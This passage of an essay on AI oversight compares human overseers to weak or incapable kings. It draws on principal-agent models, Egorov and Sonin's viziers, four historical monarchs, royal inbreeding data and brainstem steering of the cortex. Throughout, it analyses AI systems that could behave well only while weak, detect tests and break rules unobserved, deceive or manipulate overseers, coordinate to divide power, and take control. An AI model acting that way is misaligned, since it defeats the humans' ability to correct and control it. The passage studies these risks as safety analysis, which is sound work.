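The last reason is that the king's subjects may be unable to agree on a replacement. Suppose three dukes each want the throne, but each would rather keep the old king than serve another duke. Whichever duke tries to take it, the other two will side with the king, so he stays in power even though he is no one's first choice.

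Several AI systems with conflicting goals might tolerate human rule for the same reason, as a compromise that none of them likes much. Copies of one system with the same goals would not have this conflict. Even systems that disagreed might find it easier than dukes do to negotiate a division of the kingdom and keep to the agreement.

### What the king's approval is worth

A simplified version of Aghion and Tirole's model shows how much the agent's goals matter to a king who approves nearly everything. For each decision, the king has a 0.1 chance of finding the best option himself. That option is worth 100 to him, and he chooses it if he finds it. Otherwise he relies on the agent, which has a 0.9 chance of having a proposal. If neither has anything to suggest, nothing happens. The calculation leaves out the effort the king and the agent put into investigating.

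The king therefore approves the agent's proposal in 81 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9). We can compare an agent whose proposals are worth 80 to him with one whose proposals are worth minus 50.

| What happens | Chance | Worth to the king if the agent is good | Worth to the king if the agent is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The king finds the best option | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| The king approves the agent's proposal | 81% | 80 | −50 |
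| Nobody has a proposal | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all cases | | 74.8 | −30.5 |

The agent has real authority in 81 per cent of cases in both columns, but the king gains 74.8 with one agent and loses 30.5 with the other. We can therefore learn very little about how well an agent serves its principal from how often the principal overrules it.

Aghion and Tirole's principal never ends up in the bad column, because they assume that the agent's favourite project has positive value for her on average, so it makes sense for her to approve it blindly. A principal who knew that proposals were worth minus 50 would reject everything she had not worked out herself and get 10. The king loses 30.5 because he cannot tell which agent he has.

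If the king knew that he could not tell a good agent from a bad one, he could still decide based on probability. Approving is worthwhile when the chance that the agent is good exceeds 50/130, about 38 per cent. Being easily swayed matters because a bad agent needs only to persuade him that the chance is above 38 per cent, even if he remains unsure of its loyalty.

A good agent gives the king little reason to stay well informed. If he learned enough to find the best option every time, he would gain only 25.2 with the good agent, but 130.5 with the bad one. Suppose that learning that much takes effort worth 40 on the same scale. With the good agent, he would reasonably not bother, and after some years he might have forgotten how to investigate. If his agent then changed, or he replaced it with a newer one, he would need that skill again.

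Dementia can also make the king choose badly in the 10 per cent of cases that he decides himself. If his confident choices are worth minus 100 instead of 100, his average with the good agent falls from 74.8 to 54.8. He would average 72 if he decided nothing himself and let his ministers approve everything.

Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority towards the agent. A principal with too many matters to decide, or too little time for each, can look into fewer of them. Requiring several superiors to agree before they can intervene has a similar effect, so a court that must be unanimous to reject a proposal strengthens the agent, although it may look more careful. AI agents tend to leave their principals with too much to decide and too little time, because they produce a lot of work quickly.

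The kind of information the agent passes on also matters. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can verify it without effort, and soft if they can only take it as a suggestion. A mathematical proof is hard information for a mathematician and soft for most other people. Nearly all information is soft for the demented king, unless someone at court can check it for him.

### Why the court is incompetent

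Rulers often choose mediocre advisers, though a king who cannot judge would seem to need the best. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) explains why this choice can be rational. An able adviser is better at telling which plotters are likely to succeed, so he also knows better when he would gain by betraying the ruler. Weak and vulnerable rulers therefore give up competence to get loyalty.

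Suppose half of all plots against the king would succeed with the vizier's help. Joining a plot that succeeds gains the vizier 100, joining one that fails loses him 150, and staying loyal gains him nothing. If he cannot tell which plots would succeed, he would lose 25 on average by joining one, so he always stays loyal. But a vizier who can always tell will join the first plot that would succeed, and the king will be overthrown.

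Harsher punishment can keep a moderately shrewd vizier loyal, but not a brilliant one, who hardly ever joins a plot that fails. As Egorov and Sonin point out, a dictator can carry out his punishments only if he survives. A vizier who judges plots correctly more than 60 per cent of the time gains by joining those that look promising. If the king raises the penalty tenfold, to 1,500, that threshold rises to about 94 per cent.

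One of the authors called the work a toy model in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a 2013 article in The Moscow Times. He compared it to the simple models of the atom in school physics, which give a rough idea of how things work but are often no good for precise forecasts, and this report should give it about the same weight.

The problem can reinforce itself. In a later working paper, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes a dictator's fall less likely but worse for him if it happens, so he cares even more about loyalty and even less about competence. They have in mind disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which subordinates who knew better had no chance of stopping the decision.

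This explains incompetent courts only where the ruler fears his courtiers. Some bodies that oversee AI may be weak for more ordinary reasons, such as low salaries or a lack of access to the systems. But a chief executive who worries about losing her job could well prefer auditors who ask few questions.

The model applies more directly to the AI itself, with the plot replaced by an opportunity to break the rules unobserved. An agent that cannot tell a real opportunity from a test has reason to behave well in both. Hanson's point that ability is valuable to the principal still stands, but a more capable agent may also be able to tell the two apart and so know when it can get away with something.

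The dictator's solution was to hire someone duller, which doesn't suit people who want an AI because it is capable. Karnofsky's idea of limited AI, on Cold Takes, comes close to this solution. Developers might build a system that can do safety research but understands too little about human psychology to manipulate anyone, like a vizier who can keep accounts but can't plot. Karnofsky guesses that such systems could get people quite far, but he expects systems without these limits to be more powerful eventually, so the solution depends on developers being cautious enough to wait before building them.

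The standard economic models also leave out the possibility that the agent will take the principal's place. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model of dictators and their right-hand men, in which the agent can attempt a coup. This is closer to what people fear from AI than an employee who shirks.

### Three courtiers and one briefing

If no single courtier is good enough, the king could appoint more. Suppose three courtiers each catch half of the errors in the proposals that come to court. If they work independently, all three miss an error only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent of the time, so together they catch 87.5 per cent. If all three rely on the same briefing, and its contents determine which errors they catch, they all catch the same ones, so together they catch 50 per cent, no more than one courtier would alone.

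Most real courts fall somewhere in between. Suppose that the briefing leaves out the crucial evidence for 40 per cent of errors, and that each courtier independently catches five-sixths of the rest. Each still catches half overall. Three together catch just under 60 per cent, and even a hundred could not catch more than 60 per cent, because nobody can find an error without the crucial evidence. If an AI agent writes the briefing, its choice of what to include determines that limit.

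A large court can compensate for courtiers who overlook errors, but not for courtiers who cannot tell good work from bad. If twenty courtiers each catch one error in ten, independently of one another, together they will catch about 88 per cent. But if each also objects to one sound proposal in ten, together they will object to about 88 per cent of the sound proposals. The king then learns nothing from an objection, because flawed proposals are no more likely to draw one than sound proposals.

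Rost makes the related argument that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable understanding. A central bank, for example, is accountable because it publishes information about its decisions, it has to justify them to the legislature, and politicians can replace its leaders. These checks are fairly independent, so even if the bank's published reasoning is obscure, legislators with economists on their staff can question its governor and see whether inflation is on target.

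Rost expects all three checks to weaken together when an AI is far more capable than its overseers. The overseers could not follow the published reasoning, judge the justifications, or know when to impose a sanction. Every check would depend on the same ability to evaluate the AI, much as the three courtiers depend on the same briefing. Rost expects this even though he assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate.

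The argument is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in capability radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the usual checks to work. The definition doesn't establish whether AI systems will create such a gap, or in which fields. An AI could far surpass its overseers in molecular biology, and they might still be able to see that it had overspent its budget.

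Some checks may also survive without much understanding. People can withdraw electricity or money from a system they do not understand, and Rost regards sanctions as the most manageable part of accountability, provided the AI cannot get around them. He considers only a single AI, but admits that several systems with different objectives might check each other. This would be like giving the king some courtiers as capable as the realm. It would help only if the systems did not all rely on the same information or share the same training.

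### Whether anyone needs the king

A realm might also stop serving its king because it no longer needs him. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper "Gradual Disempowerment", makes this argument about whole populations. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries "because they've needed us". Countries with educated and reasonably free citizens had stronger economies and armies. If AI can do all the work and fighting, states lose that reason to treat people well.

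This can happen without anyone plotting it. Each company replaces workers because machines are cheaper, and each government follows machine advice because it is better. Duvenaud expects that politicians who rely on AI advisers will do their jobs better at first, and that voters will feel better represented. Later, the politicians may end up passing on advice they no longer assess. He thinks people could lose control this way even if every AI did exactly what its operator told it to.

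Kings are one of his examples. They once owned everything and held absolute power, but they became figureheads with little freedom to act. British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government spends the money.

The history is more violent than the example suggests. Charles I of England fought Parliament and was beheaded. James II lost his throne when he tried to defy Parliament, and Louis XVI of France was beheaded too. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers partly because they knew what had happened to those who refused. On this view, the proper parallel would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and other countries then surrendering quietly. That resembles the older fear of a sudden takeover much more than it resembles a gradual loss of influence.

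The objection is strong against anyone who cites kings as proof that power slips away unnoticed, but weaker against Duvenaud's claim about need. Kings had to bargain with their subjects because they depended on them for taxes and soldiers, and subjects who could withhold both could win. Duvenaud fears that people will have nothing left to withhold. If he is right, they would be in a worse position than Charles I's opponents, and possibly worse than Charles, who had an army.

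Another reply is that the people in charge would notice where things were heading and change their instructions, provided the AI systems running their companies and ministries answered their questions honestly. This seems right for a single institution with an attentive head. The reply is weaker where institutions compete, because they face the same pressure as Christiano's rival kingdoms. Many heads of institutions also have less freedom than their titles suggest, and spend much of their time doing what the institution needs from them.

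Duvenaud's personal estimate, a very high one, is that humanity has a 70 to 80 per cent chance of losing much of what it values by 2100. He concedes that he has no conclusive account of how people would lose even a small permanent share of the wealth, so Hanson's comfortable retirement among robots remains possible. Duvenaud is frightened by the prospect of being the useless head of an economy he does not understand and depending on its goodwill.

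### King Lear's daughters

Shakespeare's King Lear divides his kingdom between the daughters who flatter him, and discovers what they are like only after he has given up his power. Karnofsky's *AI safety seems hard to measure*, also on Cold Takes, gives four reasons why a successful safety test can mislead, and calls one of them the King Lear problem. People can observe how an AI behaves while they are in control of it, but they cannot run a clean test of how it will behave once it could take control from them.

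Karnofsky distinguishes this from the Lance Armstrong problem, which he names after the cyclist who hid his drug-taking for years. Armstrong was already breaking the rules, so a good enough inspector could have caught him. Before Lear abdicated, his daughters may have had nothing to hide except their intentions. They may not even have had those, since a daughter can be sincerely loyal while her father is powerful and discover that she isn't once he is weak.

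Bostrom's warning that an AI might behave well only while it is weak applies here too, so a long record of good service is only weak evidence of loyalty. Egorov and Sonin's brilliant vizier would have such a record, because he turns down every plot that would fail and his refusals look like devotion.

Lear could have been more careful by giving each daughter one castle and waiting a few years. That would have exposed an impatient daughter, but not one willing to wait for the kingdom. Handing over power in small steps works well against impatient or clumsy agents, and it gives people time to correct ordinary mistakes. It becomes less useful as the agent gets better at recognising the last step.

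The alternative is to examine the agent's intentions directly, which a king cannot do with his daughters. Karnofsky calls this digital neuroscience, research that tries to read an AI's aims from its internal workings. He thought that if very powerful AI was less than ten years away, researchers had about an even chance of developing a basic version in time, one good enough to detect deception or strange goals. He also warned that developers who kept discarding systems with suspicious-looking internals might end up selecting a system whose internals only looked safe.

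## Four incapable monarchs and who ruled for them

Several European monarchs kept their crowns when they could not govern. Four are well documented: Charles VI of France, Christian VII of Denmark, Ferdinand I of Austria and George III of Britain. Government continued in each monarch's name, so power went to whoever could get his signature or find an accepted substitute for it.

### Charles VI of France

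Charles became king in 1380, aged eleven, and his uncles governed until he took over in 1388. In August 1392, on a march near Le Mans, he attacked his own escort and killed several men. For his remaining thirty years he alternated between madness and lucidity. At his worst he did not recognise his wife or remember that he was king. When he recovered, he attended his council and could change what others had decided while he was ill.

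Charles's recoveries made his illness harder to deal with, because no regency could last long if he might be well the next month. His relatives competed to be near him instead. His uncle Philip, Duke of Burgundy, and his brother Louis, Duke of Orléans, both relied on grants from the royal treasury, and each got more when he had influence over the king. Philip died in 1404, and his son, John the Fearless, lost influence to Louis. On 23 November 1407 John's men murdered Louis in Paris. John boasted of it, a theologian argued at court that he had been right to kill a tyrant, and Charles pardoned John.

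Civil war followed between the Burgundians and the Orléans party, known as the Armagnacs. In 1412 the Burgundians took Charles with them to besiege the Armagnac leaders in Bourges. In 1414 the Armagnacs took him to besiege the Burgundians in Arras. He had changed sides only because the Armagnacs now had custody of him. Each time, the army that had the king was the royal army and its enemies were rebels.

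In 1418 the Burgundians captured Paris and the king. His heir, the dauphin Charles, escaped, and the following year the dauphin's companions killed John the Fearless during peace talks. John's son then allied with Henry V of England, who had already conquered Normandy. Under the Treaty of Troyes, sealed on 21 May 1420, Charles VI stayed king for life, while Henry would marry the king's daughter Catherine, govern France at once and inherit the crown. Charles VI thereby disinherited his own son, at least on paper.

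The treaty did not settle who would rule. The dauphin's supporters held most of the south, and lawyers on his side argued that a French king could not give the crown away, because the law of succession determined the next king. Henry died in August 1422 and Charles seven weeks later. The dauphin was crowned at Reims in 1429, made peace with Burgundy in 1435 and had recovered nearly all of France by 1453. Whoever held the king could do a great deal in his name, but only among people who were prepared to accept it.

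### Christian VII of Denmark

Charles's relatives needed armies to control him, but in Denmark a doctor took over the government without one. Danish law had given the king absolute power since 1665, and the country had no parliament, so anyone who could speak for the king had absolute power too.

Christian came to the throne in 1766, at sixteen. He could hold a conversation and take part in ceremonies, but he had delusions and violent moods, and he soon lost interest in government. In 1768 Johann Friedrich Struensee, a German physician, joined him on a foreign tour. Struensee was good at calming him and returned to Copenhagen as royal physician. By 1770 he was also the lover of the queen, Caroline Matilda, George III's sister.

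Struensee took control in stages. His friend Enevold Brandt became the king's companion, so the two men could largely decide who saw the king. Christian dismissed his most experienced minister, Count Bernstorff, in September 1770 and abolished the council of state in December. In July 1771 he made Struensee privy cabinet minister and gave Struensee's orders the same force as his own, so they no longer needed the king's signature.

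Struensee issued 1,069 orders in about ten months, more than three a day. He abolished torture and press censorship, limited the labour that peasants owed to landowners, stopped favouring nobles for state posts and cut spending on the court. Most people today would probably prefer his government to the one before it. Christian also seems to have liked him, so he may have been a fairly good agent for a king who approved everything.

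But Struensee had hardly any support apart from the king and queen. Nobles and officials who had lost income or posts hated him, and writers used their new freedom to attack him. When he tried to disband the Royal Life Guards, they mutinied on Christmas Eve 1771. A few weeks later, on the night of a masked ball, the king's stepmother, Juliana Maria, and a group of officers and courtiers went to Christian's bedroom and got him to sign orders to arrest Struensee, Brandt and the queen. The judges condemned Struensee for usurping royal authority, and Christian approved the sentence. Struensee and Brandt were executed on 28 April 1772. On a drawing from 1775, Christian wrote in German that he would have liked to save them both.

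Juliana Maria's party undid most of the reforms. It ruled until 1784, when the sixteen-year-old crown prince got his father to sign an order removing it from power. The prince then governed until Christian died in 1808. Danes had obeyed Christian's signature for forty years, but this did little to protect his own wishes, because they obeyed any order that someone could get him to sign.

### Ferdinand I of Austria

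Francis I of Austria knew that his eldest son, Ferdinand, could not govern. Ferdinand had frequent epileptic seizures and difficulty speaking. He was intelligent enough to learn several languages and keep a diary, but he could not manage the business of a large empire. Francis still let him inherit, because passing over the eldest son would have weakened the rule of succession on which the dynasty depended. He left instructions that Ferdinand should leave the foundations of the state unchanged and consult his uncle, Archduke Ludwig, and the chancellor, Prince Metternich.

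After Ferdinand became emperor in March 1835, the people around him argued for well over a year about who would act for him. Metternich ran foreign policy and wanted to lead the government, while Count Kolowrat controlled finance and much of domestic policy and would not work under him. They settled on a Secret State Conference, which first met on 12 December 1836. Ludwig presided, and the other permanent members were Metternich, Kolowrat and Ferdinand's younger brother, Franz Karl. The Conference was officially an advisory body, but in practice it governed and Ferdinand signed what it decided.

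This arrangement protected Ferdinand from a minister seizing power as Struensee had. Kolowrat controlled the money and Metternich had the archdukes' confidence, so neither could take over. But the two men also blocked each other's plans, and Ludwig preferred to postpone difficult decisions rather than impose them. For over eleven years, the Conference kept the empire much as Francis had left it, while its economy, towns and national movements changed.

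On 13 March 1848 crowds in Vienna demanded Metternich's dismissal. The archdukes did not defend him, and he resigned that evening. Two days later the government promised a constitution in Ferdinand's name. Kolowrat became the first constitutional prime minister and lasted a month. The court fled Vienna in May and again in October, and on 2 December Ferdinand abdicated in favour of his eighteen-year-old nephew, Franz Joseph. Ferdinand lived quietly in Prague until he died in 1875.

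The stalemate probably made things worse, but it cannot fully explain the revolution. The French had overthrown Louis Philippe, a competent king, a few weeks earlier, and there was fighting in Berlin too. Still, the Conference had no way to make a large decision quickly when it finally needed one.

### George III and a missing signature

George III fell ill in late 1788. Royal Collection Trust's *1788* describes severe stomach pains followed by confusion, which left him unable to rule by December. His eldest son, the Prince of Wales, was the obvious regent. But the prince favoured the opposition, led by Charles James Fox, so the prime minister, William Pitt, could expect to lose his job under him. Fox, who usually defended Parliament against the crown, argued that the prince had a right to rule by birth. Pitt argued that Parliament should appoint the regent and decide what powers he would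 have.

Pitt's regency bill needed the king's assent, which the king was too ill to give. A regent could have given it for him, but there would be no regent until the bill became law.

The government's solution was to use the Great Seal, which the Lord Chancellor kept and attached to the most important royal documents. The king could already appoint commissioners to give assent on his behalf by signing a document that also bore the seal. Ministers proposed that both Houses of Parliament direct the Chancellor to seal such a document without the king's signature. *affixing great seal to letters patent* (2017) reproduces a record of the Commons debate, in which the Solicitor General, John Scott, said he was glad that no one in the House had called the procedure illegal. The lack of objection did not prove that the procedure was legal, and some of the royal family thought it was not. George recovered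 a few days before the regency was due to begin on 20 February 1789, and later said that his ministers had acted correctly.

He fell ill again in late 1810, and Parliament used the same method. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* for 5 February 1811 records that members of the Commons went to the House of Lords and heard a commission under the Great Seal, and that the lords named in it then declared the royal assent. Scott, by now Lord Eldon, kept the seal as Lord Chancellor. The procedure was, as History Today's *The Regency Period Begins* puts it, "an obvious dodge", since Parliament had in effect supplied the king's consent to a law that took away his power.

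Struensee had also governed without needing the king's signature, but Parliament acted in public, after long argument, and passed a law that limited the person who gained from it. Hansard prints the whole Act, and several of its provisions would have prevented what happened in France or Denmark.

The prince could exercise royal power in his father's name, and his signature, "George P. R.", counted as the king's. No royal act was valid during the regency without the regent's authority, so a document that a courtier got the king to sign would have had no legal force. Christian's signature, by contrast, was still valid, and his enemies only had to get him to sign while he was frightened.

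The Act also gave custody of King George, and most of his household, to Queen Charlotte rather than the regent. She had a council of eight that included two archbishops and several senior judges. Any three members could question the king's doctors under oath. The council had to meet every three months and send a statement about his health to the Privy Council, the crown's formal body of advisers. The regent, who would lose power if the king recovered, therefore did not decide whether he was still ill.

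The regent did not get all of the king's powers. He could not assent to any bill that changed the succession to the throne, which was the most important issue at Troyes. For about a year he could not create peers, and he could grant most offices and pensions only for as long as the king pleased, so he could not easily fill the state with permanent allies. The keeper of the king's pocket money had to swear every year that, as far as he knew, none of it had gone to benefit a member of the House of Commons or to win influence over a seat there.

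George could also regain power. If the queen and at least four of her council judged him well enough, they would notify the Privy Council. He could then name at least nine past or present privy counsellors from outside the queen's council, and could resume power by proclamation if six of them advised it. The regent had no vote at any stage. George could ask for the queen's council to meet, but he could not restore himself by claiming to be well, which is sensible because his illness might have affected his judgment of his own health.

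Nobody ever used this procedure. George's condition worsened in July 1811, when Lord St Vincent wrote that "the physicians despair of restoring mental faculties", in a letter that the Royal Collection Trust quotes. The prince ruled as regent until his father died in 1820, so we don't know whether he would have handed power back peacefully. If he had refused, he would have had great difficulty finding officials to obey him.

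### How much a ruler's ability mattered

These four reigns, like the list of deposed child rulers, are a selection, so they cannot show how much a ruler's ability usually mattered. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) tried to measure this in *History's Masters* for 339 reigns in 13 European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries.

They began with the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who graded monarchs in the early twentieth century. Using historians' judgments, he classed 123 of these rulers as capable, 128 as incapable and 88 as neither. He also graded how well each state did during the reign, considering such things as its finances, army, commerce, and law and order. States did better under abler rulers. When a ruler was one standard deviation abler (a standard deviation measures how widely values are spread), the state's grade was 0.62 standard deviations higher.

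But Woods may have thought kings were clever because their countries prospered. Ottinger and Voigtländer needed a source of differences in ability that did not depend on how the state was doing, and they used royal inbreeding. Kings inherited their thrones regardless of ability, and royal families kept marrying relatives without knowing that this could harm their children's minds.

The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene both descend from the same copy in a shared ancestor. It is 6.25 per cent for a child of first cousins, 12.5 per cent for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25 per cent for a child of siblings. The parents of Carlos II of Spain were uncle and niece, but his coefficient was 25.4 per cent because his earlier ancestors had also married relatives. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight.

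In the 238 reigns with inbreeding figures, one standard deviation more inbreeding went with 0.314 standard deviations less ability in the ruler and a state grade 0.253 standard deviations lower. If inbreeding affected the state only through the ruler's ability, a ruler one standard deviation more able raised the state's grade by about 0.81 standard deviations (0.253 divided by 0.314). By the same method, such a ruler increased the state's territory by about 16 per cent and its urban population by about 14 per cent during one reign.

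The method's weak point is its assumption that inbreeding was linked to a state's performance only through the ruler's ability. A royal family in trouble might have been more likely to marry its cousins, so the trouble could explain both the inbred heir and the bad reign. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the calculation using only the inbreeding that came from generations before the parents, and got similar results. Inbreeding may also have damaged rulers' emotional stability, but they estimate that about three-quarters of its effect on the state came through intelligence and similar abilities. Woods believed that marriage among successful royal families produced better rulers, so his prejudices worked against the finding.

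The gains in territory and urban population do not show that abler kings governed well. These kings fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles, and their urban populations grew mainly because they took over existing towns, whose residents may not have welcomed the change.

Ottinger and Voigtländer then asked whether parliaments and other limits on royal power made a ruler's ability matter less. They scored these limits from 1 to 7 for the period five to ten years before each reign and counted a ruler as constrained if the average was above 4. The table gives the approximate effect of having a ruler who was one standard deviation more able, first from a simple comparison of reigns and then using inbreeding.

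| Outcome and method | Unconstrained ruler | Constrained ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Territory, simple comparison | +10% | 0% |
| Territory, using inbreeding | +14% | −4% |
| Urban population, simple comparison | +10% | +14% |
| Urban population, using inbreeding | +16% | −7% |

The two negative figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the inbreeding estimates show no detectable effect of ability among constrained rulers. In the simple comparison, the effect of ability on territory was also weaker under constraint, but the effect on urban population was not. The inbreeding estimates rest on only 206 reigns, and Ottinger and Voigtländer acknowledge that inbreeding only weakly predicts the part of the calculation that separates constrained rulers from the rest. They found the same pattern when they measured constraint by how often parliaments met instead of by their own scores.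 I think this is fairly good evidence that parliaments limited the damage a bad king could do to a state's territory, and weaker evidence about anything else.

The results also suggest that ministers did not usually make up for a weak king. Woods graded formal regencies separately, but when a king had a clever minister, Woods still graded the king himself. If ministers had usually made up for a king's weakness, his own ability would have made little difference, but it made a large one in states without strong parliaments. Ministers may have failed to compensate partly because choosing them also takes ability. Ottinger and Voigtländer quote the historian Earl Hamilton, who wrote that Carlos II could neither select his ministers nor keep them in power. However, the study did not measure the ministers' ability, so it does not show whether a weak king did better or worse with a brilliant one.

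### Capture, stalemate and replacement

Struensee's rise suggests that obedient officials can make a weak principal easier to exploit. If they carry out any order with the right signature, an ambitious agent needs to control only one person. An AI agent that sorts its user's messages and can also approve payments in the user's name has the same two powers as Struensee, who controlled access to the king and could sign for him. The British solution of giving these powers to different people would work here too, provided the second party is not another copy of the same system.

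Requiring several agents to agree makes capture harder, but it also blocks useful changes. Suppose a single minister approves half of all useful changes and a tenth of all harmful ones. If three such ministers judge independently and all have to agree, only 12.5 per cent of useful changes and 0.1 per cent of harmful ones get through. That works very well when doing nothing is safe, but very badly when it is dangerous, as in 1848. People who want rival AI systems to check each other would need some way to break a deadlock, and whoever breaks it gains much of the power that the rivalry was supposed to keep divided.

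Britain managed best of the four, but it did so by replacing the weak principal. Many members of Parliament could understand what a regent was doing, and they appointed one with roughly their own abilities. This is a good model for a company whose chief executive can no longer follow what its AI agents do, as long as someone else can. It is much less useful if the agents have become too capable for any human to follow, because there would be no capable human to appoint as regent.

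The biggest difference between these cases and AI is that everyone who took power from these kings was human, mortal and dependent on allies. Henry V died at thirty-five, before he could inherit France. Struensee could not rule once the guards and the court turned against him, and Metternich fell within a day when the archdukes stopped supporting him. Their rivals were about as clever as they were and could see what they were doing. An AI system does not have to age. People can withdraw their support from it, as the archdukes did from Metternich, but only while it still depends on them. None of the four reigns involved an agent that needed no allies.

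## The brainstem and the neocortex: a simple part steering a capable one

The hypothalamus and brainstem are the weak principal in the brain, and their influence, unlike a king's, does not depend on respect. They make up less than a tenth of the human brain and change little during life. They cannot represent concepts such as a salary or a wedding, yet they help set the goals that the cortex plans and reasons to achieve. A hungry mathematician stops working on a proof to look for lunch, although her hypothalamus cannot process the proof.

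The brainstem and the neocortex are a useful comparison because they show a working mechanism by which something simple steers something far more capable. The brainstem is a principal only figuratively, since a part of the brain has no intentions.

### Who has applied it to AI

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that human emotions might be "an example of alignment success", meaning success at getting a capable system to pursue the goals intended for it. Emotions evolved in a world very unlike ours but still guide what people do. In Patel's example, the brainstem drives people to mate with someone successful. The cortex works out what counts as success today, which the brainstem could never understand, and still acts on that drive.

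Elon Musk, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, made the same comparison earlier. On Lex Fridman's podcast episode *Elon Musk* (2019), he said people expect the smart part of the brain to be in charge, but "the dumb thing controls the smart thing", meaning the limbic system, a loose name for structures involved in emotion. He hoped digital superintelligence could become a third layer, far more intelligent than the cortex but able to coexist peacefully with the other two.

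By 2026 he had become less hopeful about control. He told Patel that if silicon intelligence became a million times greater than biological intelligence, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he predicted that in ten years humans would no longer be in control. These statements are hard to reconcile with his account of the brain. If the limbic system controls a cortex it cannot comprehend, a gap in intelligence does not by itself rule out control, and much must depend on how the weaker and stronger intelligences are connected.

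A LessWrong contributor gave the most explicit version in 2017, arguing that the brain had already solved the alignment problem once. In this account, the cortex began as a tool that the older brain used sparingly, for social and strategic problems. It gained more freedom as it proved useful and as ways to influence it in its own terms evolved. For example, an animal's fear of immediate danger became a person's reasoned wish not to die decades from now.

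The contributor admitted that people also work around their older impulses. Someone who keeps avoiding the gym may pay for a course in advance, knowing that he will hate to waste the money. An AI could similarly manage its human overseers by leaving them only one acceptable choice.

Critics pointed out that the older brain did not design the cortex. Evolution shaped both, slowly enough for harmful variations to die out, and AI developers will not have that much time. Another critic said that the species humans descend from are all extinct, so the arrival of a clever cortex did little to help them. Another noted that when someone's plans stray too far from ordinary human motives, other people put him in prison or hospital. The point about time seems the strongest to me, because the brain is then evidence that such an arrangement can exist, but not that engineers could find one quickly.

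### Why there is no reptilian brain

Many popular versions of the comparison rely on bad anatomy. In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that the human brain has three layers that evolved one after another: a "reptilian brain" at the bottom for instinct, a limbic system around it for emotion, and the neocortex on top for reason. The astronomer Carl Sagan made this "triune brain" famous.

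Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen explained what is wrong with the idea of a reptile brain beneath a newer one in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020). Evolution modifies parts that ancestors already had, rather than adding a new brain on top of an untouched old one. Humans do not descend from modern lizards, and lizards have their own counterpart of the cortex. Of the 14 introductory psychology textbooks they checked that discussed brain evolution, 12 contained at least one such mistake.

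Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, also rejects the triune brain, though he admits that his own division resembles it. He sorts brain parts by whether they learn from scratch, not by their evolutionary age. The learning subsystem produces useless output early in life and becomes useful through experience. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia, and makes up over 90 per cent of the brain's volume. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome largely specifies its circuits.

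This puts much of MacLean's limbic system on the same side as the neocortex. Byrnes thinks the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both sides, and even fruit flies seem to have something similar. The biggest change was in the size of the learning part. The telencephalon, which roughly corresponds to the cortex and striatum, takes up 22 per cent of brain volume in frogs, 51 per cent in chickens, 79 per cent in chimpanzees and 87 per cent in humans.

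Byrnes places the drives behind love, guilt and the sense of justice in the steering subsystem, alongside hunger and pain, so the new division also rules out a struggle between a noble cortex and a base brainstem. When a man hesitates between eating a slice of cake and keeping a promise to his doctor, the taste of the cake and his pride in keeping his word both draw on innate rewards. On this view the cortex, unlike a minister arriving at court, never had goals of its own that something else had to restrain.

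### Reflexes, bodily states, attention and reward

Some behaviour doesn't involve the learning part of the brain at all. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is probably a diving bird, and a circuit in the brainstem makes the mouse run. A mouse that had to learn this from experience might be killed the first time a bird attacked.

The genome could not connect this reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and nothing fixes in advance which of its neurons will represent birds. The steering subsystem therefore has its own visual area, the superior colliculus, and its own routes for taste and smell. These let it check some important facts without relying on the cortex, unlike a king who depends on his ministers to learn about his kingdom.

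The brainstem also alters the state of the whole body. In an underfed animal, it produces the feeling of hunger, makes food more rewarding, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. It directs attention too. Byrnes cites evidence that the human brainstem turns newborns towards faces and speech, which gives the cortex many chances to learn about people.

The brainstem's most general tool is reward. Squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning machinery, but squirrels find burying nuts rewarding and humans find social status rewarding. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, but it doesn't contain a plan, so the cortex has to find one.

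An experiment by Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson (2011) shows how little the steering part has to specify. They used a virus to make AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that drive hunger, respond to light in mice. They then switched the neurons on through an optical fibre. The mice had already eaten and would normally have taken little food at that time of day, but within minutes of stimulation they ate voraciously.

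Activating about 800 light-responsive neurons, roughly one in every 90,000 in a mouse's brain, was enough to make the mice eat. They ate more when the researchers activated more neurons or pulsed the light faster. They needed no training, and they ate rather than drank, so the signal was specific. But it carried no information about where the food was or how to reach it.

James Olds and Peter Milner showed the power of reward in 1954 by placing electrodes in rats' brains and giving each rat a lever that delivered a short burst of current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, spent 75 to 92 per cent of their time responding while the lever worked, and soon lost interest when the researchers turned off the current. The septal area is not part of Byrnes's steering subsystem, but the current probably acted on pathways that carry reward signals.

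These rats got none of the things that rewards normally signal, such as food or a mate. In later experiments, rats that could work for either food or stimulation for only a limited time each day chose stimulation until they starved. Whoever controls a learner's reward signal controls the learner, and in these experiments the researchers had taken that control from the rat's own brain.

### How a simple part can reward a complicated idea

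The body has a chemical sensor for sugar but no sensor for a good reputation. Sutskever told Patel that he found it mysterious how evolution had made people care so reliably about their social standing, since the brain has to do a lot of processing just to work out what that standing is.

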